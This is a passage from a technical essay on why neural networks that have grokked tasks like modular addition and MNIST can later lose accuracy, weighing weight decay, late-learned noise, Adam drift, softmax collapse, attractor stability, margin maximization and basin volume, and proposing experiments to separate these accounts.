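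Weight decay prevents most of this. With wd = 0.1, the weights settle at 0.91 and 0.45, and the test error ends at about 0.01 instead of 0.25. The penalty has a much larger effect on the second weight because the training data constrain it only weakly.

### A signal that appears and then disappears

*Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) studies the same process in a large weight matrix. Its linear model learns from the noisy outputs of a "teacher", a matrix with a single meaningful direction. Half of the input directions are fast to learn, and the other half are slow.

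They tracked the eigenvalues of the symmetric sum of the learned matrix and its transpose. At the start, random initial weights produce a broad bulk of eigenvalues that hides the teacher's direction. As the model learns along the fast directions, one eigenvalue can separate from the bulk, and its eigenvector points partly towards the teacher's direction. Later, the model fits the noise along the slow directions, and the bulk widens and can reabsorb the separate eigenvalue.

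Their formulas show that most of the noise appears late in training. Suppose the slow directions learn at a hundredth the speed of the fast ones, as in the two-input example, and there are as many training examples as inputs. In the model's units, the variance of the random weights among the slow directions starts at 4, is only about 5 at time 10, and ends at 200. Among the fast directions, it falls from 4 to 2. By time 10, the fast directions have learned almost all their share of the signal, so for a long period the signal is present without most of the noise.

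Coeurdoux and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the strength of the signal. A weak signal never separates from the bulk, and a strong one separates and stays separate. A signal of intermediate strength appears and later disappears, but only if the learning speeds differ enough. They found the same outcomes in simulations with a continuous range of speeds.

Coeurdoux and colleagues measured how closely the separate eigenvector matched the teacher, and found the best match partway through the period when the eigenvector was visible. The disappearance of an eigenvalue isn't the same as a loss of test accuracy, and they leave a rigorous analysis of test error to future work.

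### Does late-learned noise fit the reported collapses?

This explanation fits the weight-decay results on MNIST, because weight decay limits how much noise a model can learn in slow directions. It also partly fits the collapsed addition network, where the waves of the addition rule had grown stronger but stood out less from everything around them. Similarly, in Coeurdoux and colleagues' model, the teacher's contribution remains in the weights after the noise has hidden it. But the signal in their model levels off, while the rule's contribution to the addition network's scores grew almost ninefold.

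The source of the noise is less clear. Every answer in the addition table is correct, so the labels contain no noise. The MNIST labels are mostly correct too, but a sample of 1,000 images will contain accidental patterns, such as a pixel that is bright only in images of one digit. A network could slowly learn these patterns and make mistakes on new images as a result.

Learning noise doesn't always harm generalization either. Wei Hu describes a proof about a two-layer network whose training set includes some wrong labels. After one training step, the network fits all the labels but does little better than guessing on new examples. Later, it classifies new examples almost perfectly while still reproducing the wrong labels. The proof covers only a limited number of steps, so it doesn't rule out a later decline.

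The model fits the pattern of weights worst. In the model, noise spreads over many weights and none becomes extreme, so shuffling the matrix should leave few or no correlation traps. But the collapsed MNIST network had a few enormous weights and several traps. Coeurdoux and colleagues say that their model isn't meant to reproduce the heavy-tailed spectra of deep networks, so late-learned noise could still have contributed to the fall in accuracy, though something else would have to explain the extreme weights.

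### Could Adam produce the extreme weights?

Adam divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so it can take nearly full-sized steps even when gradients are tiny. A simple calculation shows how far this could move a weight in Prakash and Martin's main run.

The initial first-layer weights lay between −0.29 and 0.29, so the weight that ended at −14.78 had moved by at least 14.5. At a learning rate of 0.0005, moving that far takes about 29,000 full-sized steps in the same direction, or 0.3% of the nine million steps after the peak. A steady push 0.3% as large as the gradient's typical fluctuations would therefore be enough to move the weight this far in those nine million steps.

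Random movement would not explain the extreme weights. Nine million full-sized steps in random directions would typically move a weight by about 1.5, so reaching 14.5 would be extraordinarily unlikely. Random movement would also spread all the weights by similar amounts, but most stayed near zero. If Adam caused the extreme weights, a few weights must have received a persistent push that the others did not.

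Rare gradients are one possible source of the extreme weight. Adam's running average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. If a weight receives no gradient for several thousand steps, this average falls close to zero, and the next gradient produces unusually large steps. With the settings Prakash and Martin used, a single isolated gradient would move the weight by about 0.016 in total, whether the gradient was 0.001 or 0.00001. About 900 such gradients in the same direction would produce a weight that extreme. This could happen to the weights of a unit that rarely switches on. The effect follows from Adam's update rule, but no one has checked whether it happened in this network.

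Drift of this kind would explain why weight decay helps. Under AdamW, a weight that is pushed steadily in one direction stops growing when the shrinkage at each step equals the push. With a push of 0.3% of a full step and a weight decay of 0.01, the weight settles at a magnitude of about 0.3. Weight decay would therefore keep the weight that reaches −14.78 without it at an ordinary size.

The timing also fits in the run with a multiplier of 4 instead of 8, where Prakash and Martin placed both phase boundaries about twice as early. Adam's steps don't depend on the size of the weights, so weights half as large should change by the same proportion in half as many steps. This is weak support, because the boundaries are round numbers and it is unclear how the researchers rescaled the network.

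In their first paper, Prakash and Martin mention similar results from a similar model trained with very large learning rates, which suggests that large steps can produce traps. But they also cite research suggesting that stochastic gradient descent can make a few weights abnormally large, so the cause may not be specific to Adam.

Weight growth alone doesn't explain a collapse in generalization. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks trained with Adam and no weight decay grokked modular addition and subtraction while the overall size of their weights kept increasing. On MNIST, the damage would have to depend on which weights grow. A first-layer weight of −14.78 can switch off a unit whenever a particular pixel is bright. The rest of the network can adjust so that it still classifies the training images correctly, but it may misclassify new images in which that pixel is bright.

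Replacing the trap directions generally didn't restore the lost accuracy, which is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, that a few extreme weights mask an otherwise intact solution. Drift might still have started the decline, because the other weights could have adjusted to the extreme ones, and removing the extreme weights wouldn't undo those adjustments.

### Softmax collapse

Very long training can also lead to softmax collapse, a rounding error that Prieto and colleagues found in networks trained with cross-entropy loss.

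If the possible answers have the scores z₁, z₂, …, the loss for an example is

−ln(e^(z_right) / Σ e^(z_k))

where z_right is the score of the right answer. Prieto and colleagues found that once a network had fitted its training data, the gradient pointed largely along the existing weights, especially in the last layer. Steps in this direction mostly enlarge the scores and leave the answers the same.

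Eventually, the right answer's exponential is so much larger than the others that adding them to it doesn't change the rounded sum. This happens when the right answer's score leads by about 16 with 32-bit numbers, or about 36 with 64-bit numbers. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, so the loss and the gradient for that answer's score are both 0.

Prieto and colleagues trained networks on modular addition without regularization and counted how many training examples the collapse affected. Test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began, and the collapse began later with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. When they replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly, networks that had only memorized went on to grok.

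Softmax collapse can't explain the MNIST runs, which used squared error and 64-bit numbers. It would also have stopped the network from learning, but the MNIST weights continued to change and accuracy fell.

It may be relevant to the addition network if Prakash and Martin trained that network with cross-entropy. After the collapse, the rule gave the right answer an average lead of about 180 over its closest competitor, far beyond the point where the 64-bit softmax fails. Steady growth probably didn't produce this lead, because with Adam's default settings, the gradient for an example falls to about the size of ε once the lead reaches 18, and the steps then become much smaller. Sudden instabilities such as slingshots, or a minority of training pairs whose leads stayed small, could have enlarged the scores. Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots may prevent a complete softmax collapse,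 which would let a network keep changing.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The explanations predict different outcomes if researchers take a network at its peak test accuracy and continue training it without weight decay.

| Experiment | A different solution favored late | Noise learned late | Optimizer drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the training loss | Can stay nearly flat | Must keep falling | Can stay nearly flat or spike |
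| Switch to plain gradient descent on all the training data | Accuracy still falls | Accuracy still falls | Accuracy stays high |
| Use AdamW with a larger ε | Accuracy still falls | Accuracy still falls | The fall slows or stops |
| Cap the size of the largest weights | Little effect | Little effect | Accuracy stays high |

Switching to plain gradient descent can make the weights move extremely slowly. With a learning rate of 0.0005 and a steady gradient of 0.000001, a weight would move by less than 0.005 in nine million steps. Stable accuracy would then show only that the network had hardly changed. A fairer comparison would raise the learning rate and continue until both networks reached the same training loss. It would also use every training image at each step, since random batches might themselves produce large weights.

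Capping the weights during training tests whether extreme weights are necessary for the decline. Shrinking these weights after a network has collapsed tests only whether they are still causing errors. Both experiments need a control in which researchers change the same number of ordinary weights by a similar total amount.

No published study appears to have run any of these tests on a network that was losing accuracy after grokking. Prakash and Martin compared two values of weight decay, changed the scale of the weights and replaced trap directions. Their weight-decay comparison is evidence against the form of misgrokking that Lyu and colleagues proved, but late-learned noise and optimizer drift would both produce the same result. Neither Thilak and colleagues' comparison of ε values nor Manir and Rupa's long stable run isolates the optimizer's effect on a solution that already generalizes.

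Optimizer drift fits the evidence from the MNIST network best, because it accounts for both the few extreme weights and the protective effect of weight decay. Tracking those weights across saved checkpoints could strengthen or weaken this explanation. Drift would become more likely if the weights grew steadily, starting before test accuracy fell. If they became extreme only after most of the accuracy had gone, they would be a consequence of the decline or a separate effect of long training.

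## Is a grokked solution a stable attractor?

Optimizer drift can move a network away from a generalizing solution only if training doesn't pull it back. Whether training does depends on how stable the solution is, and stability can be defined in several ways.

### Kinds of stability

At a fixed point, a training step leaves the weights unchanged. At a local minimum, no nearby setting of the weights has a lower total loss. An attractor is a state that training returns to after a small disturbance. A metastable state also survives small disturbances, but noise or a larger disturbance eventually drives the network out of it.

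The loss (x² − 1)² for a single weight x has zero slope at −1, 0 and 1, so all three are fixed points. But 0 is a local maximum, and a weight that starts at 0.01 moves away to 1. Only −1 and 1 are local minima and attractors. If random kicks keep hitting the weight, it will eventually cross the maximum at 0, which makes both minima metastable.

A network can stay near a fixed point for a long time even if that point isn't an attractor. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a two-layer network that moves from saddle to saddle as it learns modular addition. A saddle is a fixed point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Each saddle corresponds to another frequency appearing in the network. A long flat stretch in a training curve is therefore weak evidence for an attractor.

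A local minimum isn't always an attractor. The loss (uv − 1)² is zero wherever uv = 1, which is a curve of minima. If a disturbance pushes the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0.6), gradient descent with small steps returns them to the curve at about (1.97, 0.51), rather than to (1, 1). Only the curve as a whole is an attractor. *How to explain grokking* (2024) notes that in networks with many more weights than they need, the minima merge into a connected set of this kind. Test accuracy can vary along the set, so the training loss alone may not keep a network in the part that generalizes.

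With cross-entropy loss and no weight decay, the loss may have no minimum for training to return to. Suppose a single weight w sets the right answer's lead over the other answers, so that the loss is about e^(−w). Under gradient descent, w grows roughly as the logarithm of time, and a lead of 20 takes about 22,000 times as long to reach as a lead of 10. The direction of the weight vector, θ/‖θ‖, can still settle while the weights keep growing, so a stable solution in this case is a direction to which training returns. As the weights grow, a disturbance of fixed size changes their direction less, but training also takes longer to correct it.

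### Ridge regression has one attractor

Ridge regression is linear regression with weight decay. Its total loss is a bowl with a single lowest point. One step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from that point, along each main direction of the training data, by

1 − learning rate × (λ + wd)

where λ measures how strongly the data constrain the direction. With a small enough learning rate, every factor lies between 0 and 1, even in directions that the data don't constrain at all (λ = 0). Training therefore reaches the same solution from every start and recovers from any disturbance, however large.

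*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that this model can grok. The training labels come from a linear "teacher" that the model can represent exactly. The model has more weights than training examples and starts with large random weights. Training error falls quickly because the data strongly constrain some directions in weight space. In the other directions, only weight decay removes the random starting weights, so they persist and keep test error high. The lower bound on the delay before test error falls is proportional to 1/wd, where wd is the weight decay coefficient.

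The theorem also says that test error stays below any chosen level ε at all sufficiently late steps. A lasting collapse is therefore impossible under its conditions, which include a weight decay that is small relative to ε and a number of examples of at least the order of

(b²‖θ*‖²/ε)²

where b is the largest length of an input's features and θ* stands for the teacher's weights.

The strength of this guarantee depends on ε. In the ridge-regression experiments of Xu and colleagues, inputs have 1,000 features and a typical length of 1, the teacher's weights also have length 1, and success means a test error of at most 0.01. A model that always outputs zero would meet this criterion, with a test error of 0.001. The high initial test error, about 1, came from the model's random starting weights. The drop in test error in these runs therefore reflects the decay of those weights and is little evidence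 of how well the model learned the teacher. The theorem can cover more demanding cases, such as a teacher that relies on a few high-variance features.

An attractor can also generalize badly. In the earlier example with one useful and one irrelevant input, training without weight decay passed through a nearly perfect state, which was not a fixed point, and settled at a much worse one. Label noise caused the difference, and Xu and colleagues leave noisy labels as an open problem. They warn that when the model can't represent the teacher exactly, a very small weight decay may prevent generalization entirely.

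### Switching off weight decay in the linear model

If wd = 0, the factor for an unconstrained direction is 1, so a disturbance in that direction neither shrinks nor grows. Suppose a model with the settings above and 100 training examples has generalized, and random noise of typical size 0.1 is then added to each of its 1,000 weights. The noise adds about 0.01 to the test error. Training soon removes the tenth of this that lies in constrained directions, which leaves 0.009. With the learning rate of 1 and weight decay of 0.0001 that Xu and colleagues used, the remaining added error then falls by 63% every 5,000 steps, but without weight decay it is permanent.

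Switching off weight decay after grokking would do no harm by itself in this model, provided the labels contain no noise. The weights are already close to zero in directions that the training data don't constrain, and gradient steps can't change them in those directions, because every gradient is a combination of training inputs, even with random batches. Adam's rescaled steps generally aren't combinations of training inputs, so Adam can push the weights in the unconstrained directions.

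Repeated pushes add up when nothing opposes them. If each step adds an independent random push of size s, the typical displacement after T steps is s√T without weight decay. With weight decay, it levels off at

s / √(2 × learning rate × wd)

For the learning rate and weight decay of Prakash and Martin's stable MNIST run, this limit equals the displacement from 100,000 steps without weight decay. Their collapsing run continued for nine million steps after its peak, long enough for a displacement about nine times as large. An MNIST network isn't a linear model, and most of its weights stayed near zero, so random pushes can't have been strong. Still, the calculation offers one reason the same solution could last with weight decay but deteriorate without it, even if training favors no particular alternative.

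### One or two stable states in the toy model

Ridge regression has only one minimum, whereas a network may have several. Varma and colleagues' toy model of circuit efficiency is simple enough that we can count its minima. They proved which split between the two circuits has the lowest total loss, but their theorem doesn't cover local minima, so we calculate those below.

As before, fix the total output at 1. The generalizing circuit supplies w_G and the memorizing circuit the rest, so the weight-decay cost is

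cost = P_G² w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² (1 − w_G)^(2/κ)

Its second derivative with respect to w_G is

(2/κ)(2/κ − 1) × [P_G² w_G^(2/κ − 2) + P_M² (1 − w_G)^(2/κ − 2)]

The bracket is always positive, so the sign depends only on κ. If κ is below 2, the cost curve is a bowl whose single minimum is a mixture of both circuits. If κ is above 2, the curve is an arch, so the one interior point where the slope is zero is a maximum and both ends are local minima. A purely generalizing network and a purely memorizing one are then both stable, even though one of them usually has a higher cost.

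The reason is that a small circuit is expensive to start when κ is above 2. With κ = 3, giving the memorizing circuit 0.1% of the output takes 1% of the squared weight it would need for the full output. The saving in the generalizing circuit is only about 0.07%. Memorization has to grow past the top of the arch before further growth pays off. That point is where

w_M / w_G = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(κ − 2))

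The two stable states remain even if the total output can vary, because the initial penalty for adding a small enough amount of the missing circuit is still larger than any gain from it.

The next table gives the tipping point for κ = 3 and P_G = 1. A smaller P_M corresponds to a smaller training set.

| P_M | Cheaper state | Share of output that must move to memorization before a generalizing network tips over |
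|---|---|---|
| 2 | Generalizing | 98.5% |
| 1 | Neither | 50% |
| 0.8 | Memorizing | 21% |
| 0.5 | Memorizing | 1.5% |

A grokked network with κ = 3 would therefore keep generalizing even if its training set shrank somewhat below D_crit. At P_M = 0.8, it would keep generalizing unless a fifth of its output shifted to memorization, while a memorizing network on the same data would keep memorizing. At P_M = 0.5, the generalizing state still exists, but a trace of leftover memorization is enough to push the network out of it.

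### Does the observed ungrokking fit?

Ungrokking doesn't rule out two stable states. The rule produced more than 95% of the size of the logits in Varma and colleagues' generalizing networks, so something else could have produced a few percent. That could be enough to push a network past the tipping point on very small datasets.

Intermediate results are harder to reconcile with κ above 2. Ungrokked networks often settled at middling test accuracy, and the ratio between the two circuits' contributions changed steadily with dataset size, whereas two stable states would predict a jump. The size of the change even allows a rough estimate of κ. For κ below 2, the toy model gives

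w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

The largest dataset in those runs was almost four times the size of the smallest. If the squared weight needed for memorization grows in proportion to the number of pairs, P_M roughly doubles over this range. For a doubling to produce the observed million-fold change in the ratio, the exponent must be about 20, which means κ is about 1.8. The known bias in Varma and colleagues' method of separating the two contributions also affects this estimate.

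If κ is interpreted as a number of layers, as the model proposes, it should be higher, because a signal in these transformers passes through at least four weight matrices in a row. The value may be lower because the two circuits share weights such as the embedding, which would make it easier to start memorizing a little than it is in the model. In that case, κ summarizes how the circuits interact and can't be found by counting layers.

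However, a single mixed minimum probably doesn't explain everything, because grokked networks kept the rule with less data than networks trained from scratch needed to learn it. Unfinished training may explain part of that gap. But if a network has several generalizing circuits of different efficiency, as Varma and colleagues suspect, many mixtures are possible, and a network can stay in one for millions of steps before moving to another. The long plateau in their semi-grokking run looks like such a state.

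### The solution with the largest margin

Without weight decay, nothing in the toy model favors one circuit over another. But training with cross-entropy can still favor a large margin. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) works out the maximum-margin solution for modular addition.

They studied a network with one hidden layer, in which each unit adds a weight for input a to a weight for input b, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by a separate weight for each possible answer. The margin of an input pair is the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer, and the network's margin is the smallest margin over all pairs. To compare margins fairly, they limit the overall size of the weights, which they measure by cubing the length of each unit's weight vector and adding the cubes.

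If the network has at least 4(p − 1) hidden units and trains on every pair, then in any solution with the largest possible margin, each unit uses a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one unit. For p = 113, this requires at least 448 units, and there are 56 frequencies. Other solutions without this structure also add every pair correctly, but with a smaller margin.

The proof treats finding the largest margin as a game between two players. One weights the pairs to make the average lead small, and the other sets the network's parameters to make it large. If neither player can improve, the network has the largest margin. Because all pairs play the same role in addition, Morwani and colleagues guess that the first player weights them equally. They also replace the closest wrong answer with a weighted average of all the wrong answers. The average lead then becomes a sum over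 units, so they can optimize each unit separately, and the best unit uses one frequency. Finally, they combine units of different frequencies so that every pair has the same lead.

This matters for long runs because the pressure that remains late in training would push networks towards the rotation mechanism. Morwani and colleagues use an earlier theorem that the margin of the best solution approaches the maximum as regularization shrinks towards zero. In their experiments, networks with small regularization came close to that maximum, and a ReLU network trained with ordinary weight decay on addition modulo 71 also learned nearly pure waves.

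The result doesn't prove that a grokked network will keep generalizing. It describes the best solution overall, but training may stop at or move towards another. It uses an unusual measure of weight size and doesn't show where Adam would end up. It also assumes that the network trains on all the pairs, which leaves none to test on.

Removing pairs can only raise the largest possible margin or leave it unchanged, because fewer pairs constrain it. The rule keeps its old margin on the remaining pairs, but a memorizing solution may now have a larger one. Margin at a fixed weight size is closely related to circuit efficiency, so a critical dataset size should exist here as well. This would be one way a grokked network could ungrok without weight decay.

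The theorem also affects how to interpret the collapsed addition network of Prakash and Martin, in which the embedding's energy had spread from three frequencies to many. Moving towards the largest-margin solution would also spread the energy, since that solution uses every frequency, but each hidden unit would keep a single frequency and accuracy would remain perfect. This network lost accuracy, so it did not move towards that solution. To describe how it changed instead, researchers would need to measure the frequencies of individual hidden units as well as the total.

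Varma and colleagues mention another case in which weight decay seems to determine whether a general solution lasts. Singh and colleagues studied transformers that first learn to answer by using examples in their input, a skill that carries over to new material. Further training without weight decay led the networks to rely instead on information stored in their weights, but the original skill remained strong when weight decay was used. Varma and colleagues propose that circuit efficiency explains this too. The skill isn't a grokked rule, but the pattern matches the two MNIST runs.

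### Noise and volume

When motion is random, the volume each kind of solution occupies also matters. If kicks are equally likely in every direction and a network has time to visit all the settings with the same low training loss, it spends time in each region in proportion to the region's volume. Physicists use entropy, the logarithm of that volume, because volumes can differ enormously. A region that is 1% wider than another in each of 10,000 directions has about 10⁴³ times its volume.

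*How to explain grokking* describes grokking as a random walk over the parameter settings with zero training loss. These settings include narrow ravines and wide valleys, and the network moves among them until it reaches a wide valley around the general rule. In this account, the expected wait depends exponentially on a difference in free energy, a quantity that combines loss and entropy. Adding training examples shrinks the region where the network starts, so grokking happens sooner.

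The same reasoning, applied in reverse, implies that a grokked network is only metastable and could eventually return to memorization. If both regions have the same training loss, the expected time to return should equal the expected time to grok multiplied by the ratio of the generalizing region's volume to the memorizing region's. If the generalizing region were a thousand times as large, the return would take a thousand times as long as grokking. If the memorizing region were larger, random motion would undo grokking faster than it had produced it. Removing training examples should enlarge the memorizing region and speed up the return, which would be a form of ungrokking driven by noise.

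All this requires noise, but many of the best-known grokking experiments use every training example at each step, so their networks follow a fixed path and don't wander at random unless the optimizer becomes unstable.

### Which solutions take up more room?

Two groups have measured the size of these regions, and their results seem at first to disagree. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) treated a transformer's weights as particles in a physical system and its training loss as the energy. They estimated how many weight settings exist at each combination of training loss and test accuracy on arithmetic tasks. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that generalizing states fill a much larger space than memorizing ones, and that the number of available states doesn't drop sharply anywhere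 between the two. Random motion of the weights should then keep a grokked network among the generalizing states.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found the opposite for individual networks. They calculated the volume of the basin around a network's trained weights by measuring how far they could move in each of 500 random directions before the training loss passed a threshold. For arithmetic modulo 97, with 33% of the data, they compared networks at different points between 500 and 5,000 passes through the training set. Over this period, the training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose greatly. The volume shrank steadily, even while test accuracy was still flat.

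Their MNIST results count just as much against the idea that volume protects a good solution. They measured basins using only 60 training images. Networks trained on those 60 images had much larger basins than networks trained on all 60,000, but in one comparison they reached only 67.5% test accuracy, against 97.7% for training on the full set. So on a small training set, a good solution can sit in a small basin surrounded by much larger basins whose solutions generalize worse. Prakash and Martin's MNIST network, trained on only 1,000 images, may have been in a similar position at its peak.

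Both sets of measurements can be right, because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues estimate the total number of states of each kind. Fan and colleagues measure one basin at a time and point out that many small basins can add up to a large volume. Their method also counts only settings reachable in a straight line from the starting point, and a single unusually long direction can dominate the estimate. For modular arithmetic, they found that volumes varied about as much between random seeds as between networks trained on different amounts of data.

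The total affects where a network ends up if it wanders indefinitely, and the shape of the local basin affects how soon it leaves. Neither measurement gives the rate of escape, which also depends on the passages between basins. A small basin with no easy exit could hold a network longer than a large one with many easy exits.

Entropy can also depend on the training loss. Generalizing states might outnumber memorizing ones at a loss of 0.01 but not at 0.00001. A network trained for millions of steps without weight decay may reach losses well below those at which researchers have compared the two kinds of state.

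Analogies with physics don't settle the question either. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares memorization to a liquid that cools so fast that it freezes into a disordered glass, and grokking to the glass's slow relaxation into "a more stable configuration" with higher entropy. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) describes nearly the reverse, a change from a "liquid" network with high entropy to a sparse, "solid" one with low entropy. The two papers use entropy in different senses, since the second applies it to the distribution of the weights and not to the number of solutions. Both call the final state stable, but that conclusion comes from the analogy. Testing it would require disturbing a network in the final state and seeing whether it returns.

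### Disturbing a network

Chan and colleagues come closest to such a test. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute (x² + y) modulo 67, with 20 runs per setting, and added noise to the weights at two strengths. They used the weaker noise, with a spread of 0.00001, only as a probe. They copied a network at some point in training, gave each copy different noise, and measured how similar the copies' weights remained.

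During memorization, the copies stayed close together. After the networks generalized, the copies drifted apart, but each moved very little and all appeared to stay in one basin. Networks on a connected set of minima behave this way, because noise can move them along the set while the training loss keeps them from leaving it. Copies branched after 100 or 1,000 passes through the data stayed almost identical for a long time. With AdamW, the distance a network moved in 20 passes fell from about 1 early in training to about 0.0001 after 10,000 passes. A grokked network may therefore look stable in a run of ordinary length only because it has almost stopped moving.

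The stronger disturbance swapped random pairs of weights within a layer, moving about 2% of the weights each time. Chan and colleagues triggered a swap when the network's path through weight space became nearly straight, and canceled it if the training loss rose above its value at the start of training. With these swaps and no weight decay, networks generalized after about 650 passes, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW with weight decay and only the weak noise. Adding large random noise instead of swapping weights had a similar effect.

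An exchange leaves the overall size of the weights unchanged, so the speed-up doesn't come directly from smaller weights. The speed-up suggests that memorization is metastable in this set-up, since strong enough perturbations drive the network out of it. The experiment provides less evidence about whether a network can return from generalization to memorization, because Chan and colleagues designed the exchanges to speed up generalization and don't analyze how a network that has already generalized recovers from one.

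*An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) describes related experiments by another group, who also disturbed networks on the plateau before grokking. The strength of the disturbance consistently affected when the networks generalized. The barrier in test loss between disturbed and undisturbed networks shrank towards zero, which suggests that they ended up in the same connected region.

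A direct test of stability would disturb a network well after it has grokked, continue training on the same data and measure how much of its test accuracy returns. Running it both with and without weight decay would separate several of the accounts above:

| Account | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Recovers from any disturbance | Keeps whatever part of the disturbance the data don't constrain |
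| Toy model, κ below 2 | Returns to the same mixture | No prediction |
| Toy model, κ above 2 | Recovers only if the disturbance stays below the tipping point | No prediction |
| Margin maximization on modular addition, with enough data | Recovers if the weight decay is weak and training finds the best solution | The direction of the weights may return, but very slowly |
| Random motion, if generalizing states fill more space | Returns under lasting noise | Returns under lasting noise |

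The type of disturbance matters as much as its size. In a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, a random change to the weights has almost no component in any particular direction, including the direction of a memorizing solution, so the network could survive large random changes and still be easy to push into memorization. A harder test would train a grokked network briefly on random labels, so that it starts to memorize, and then return it to the original data. If there is a tipping point, networks would return to full accuracy only if their time on the random labels stayed below some threshold.
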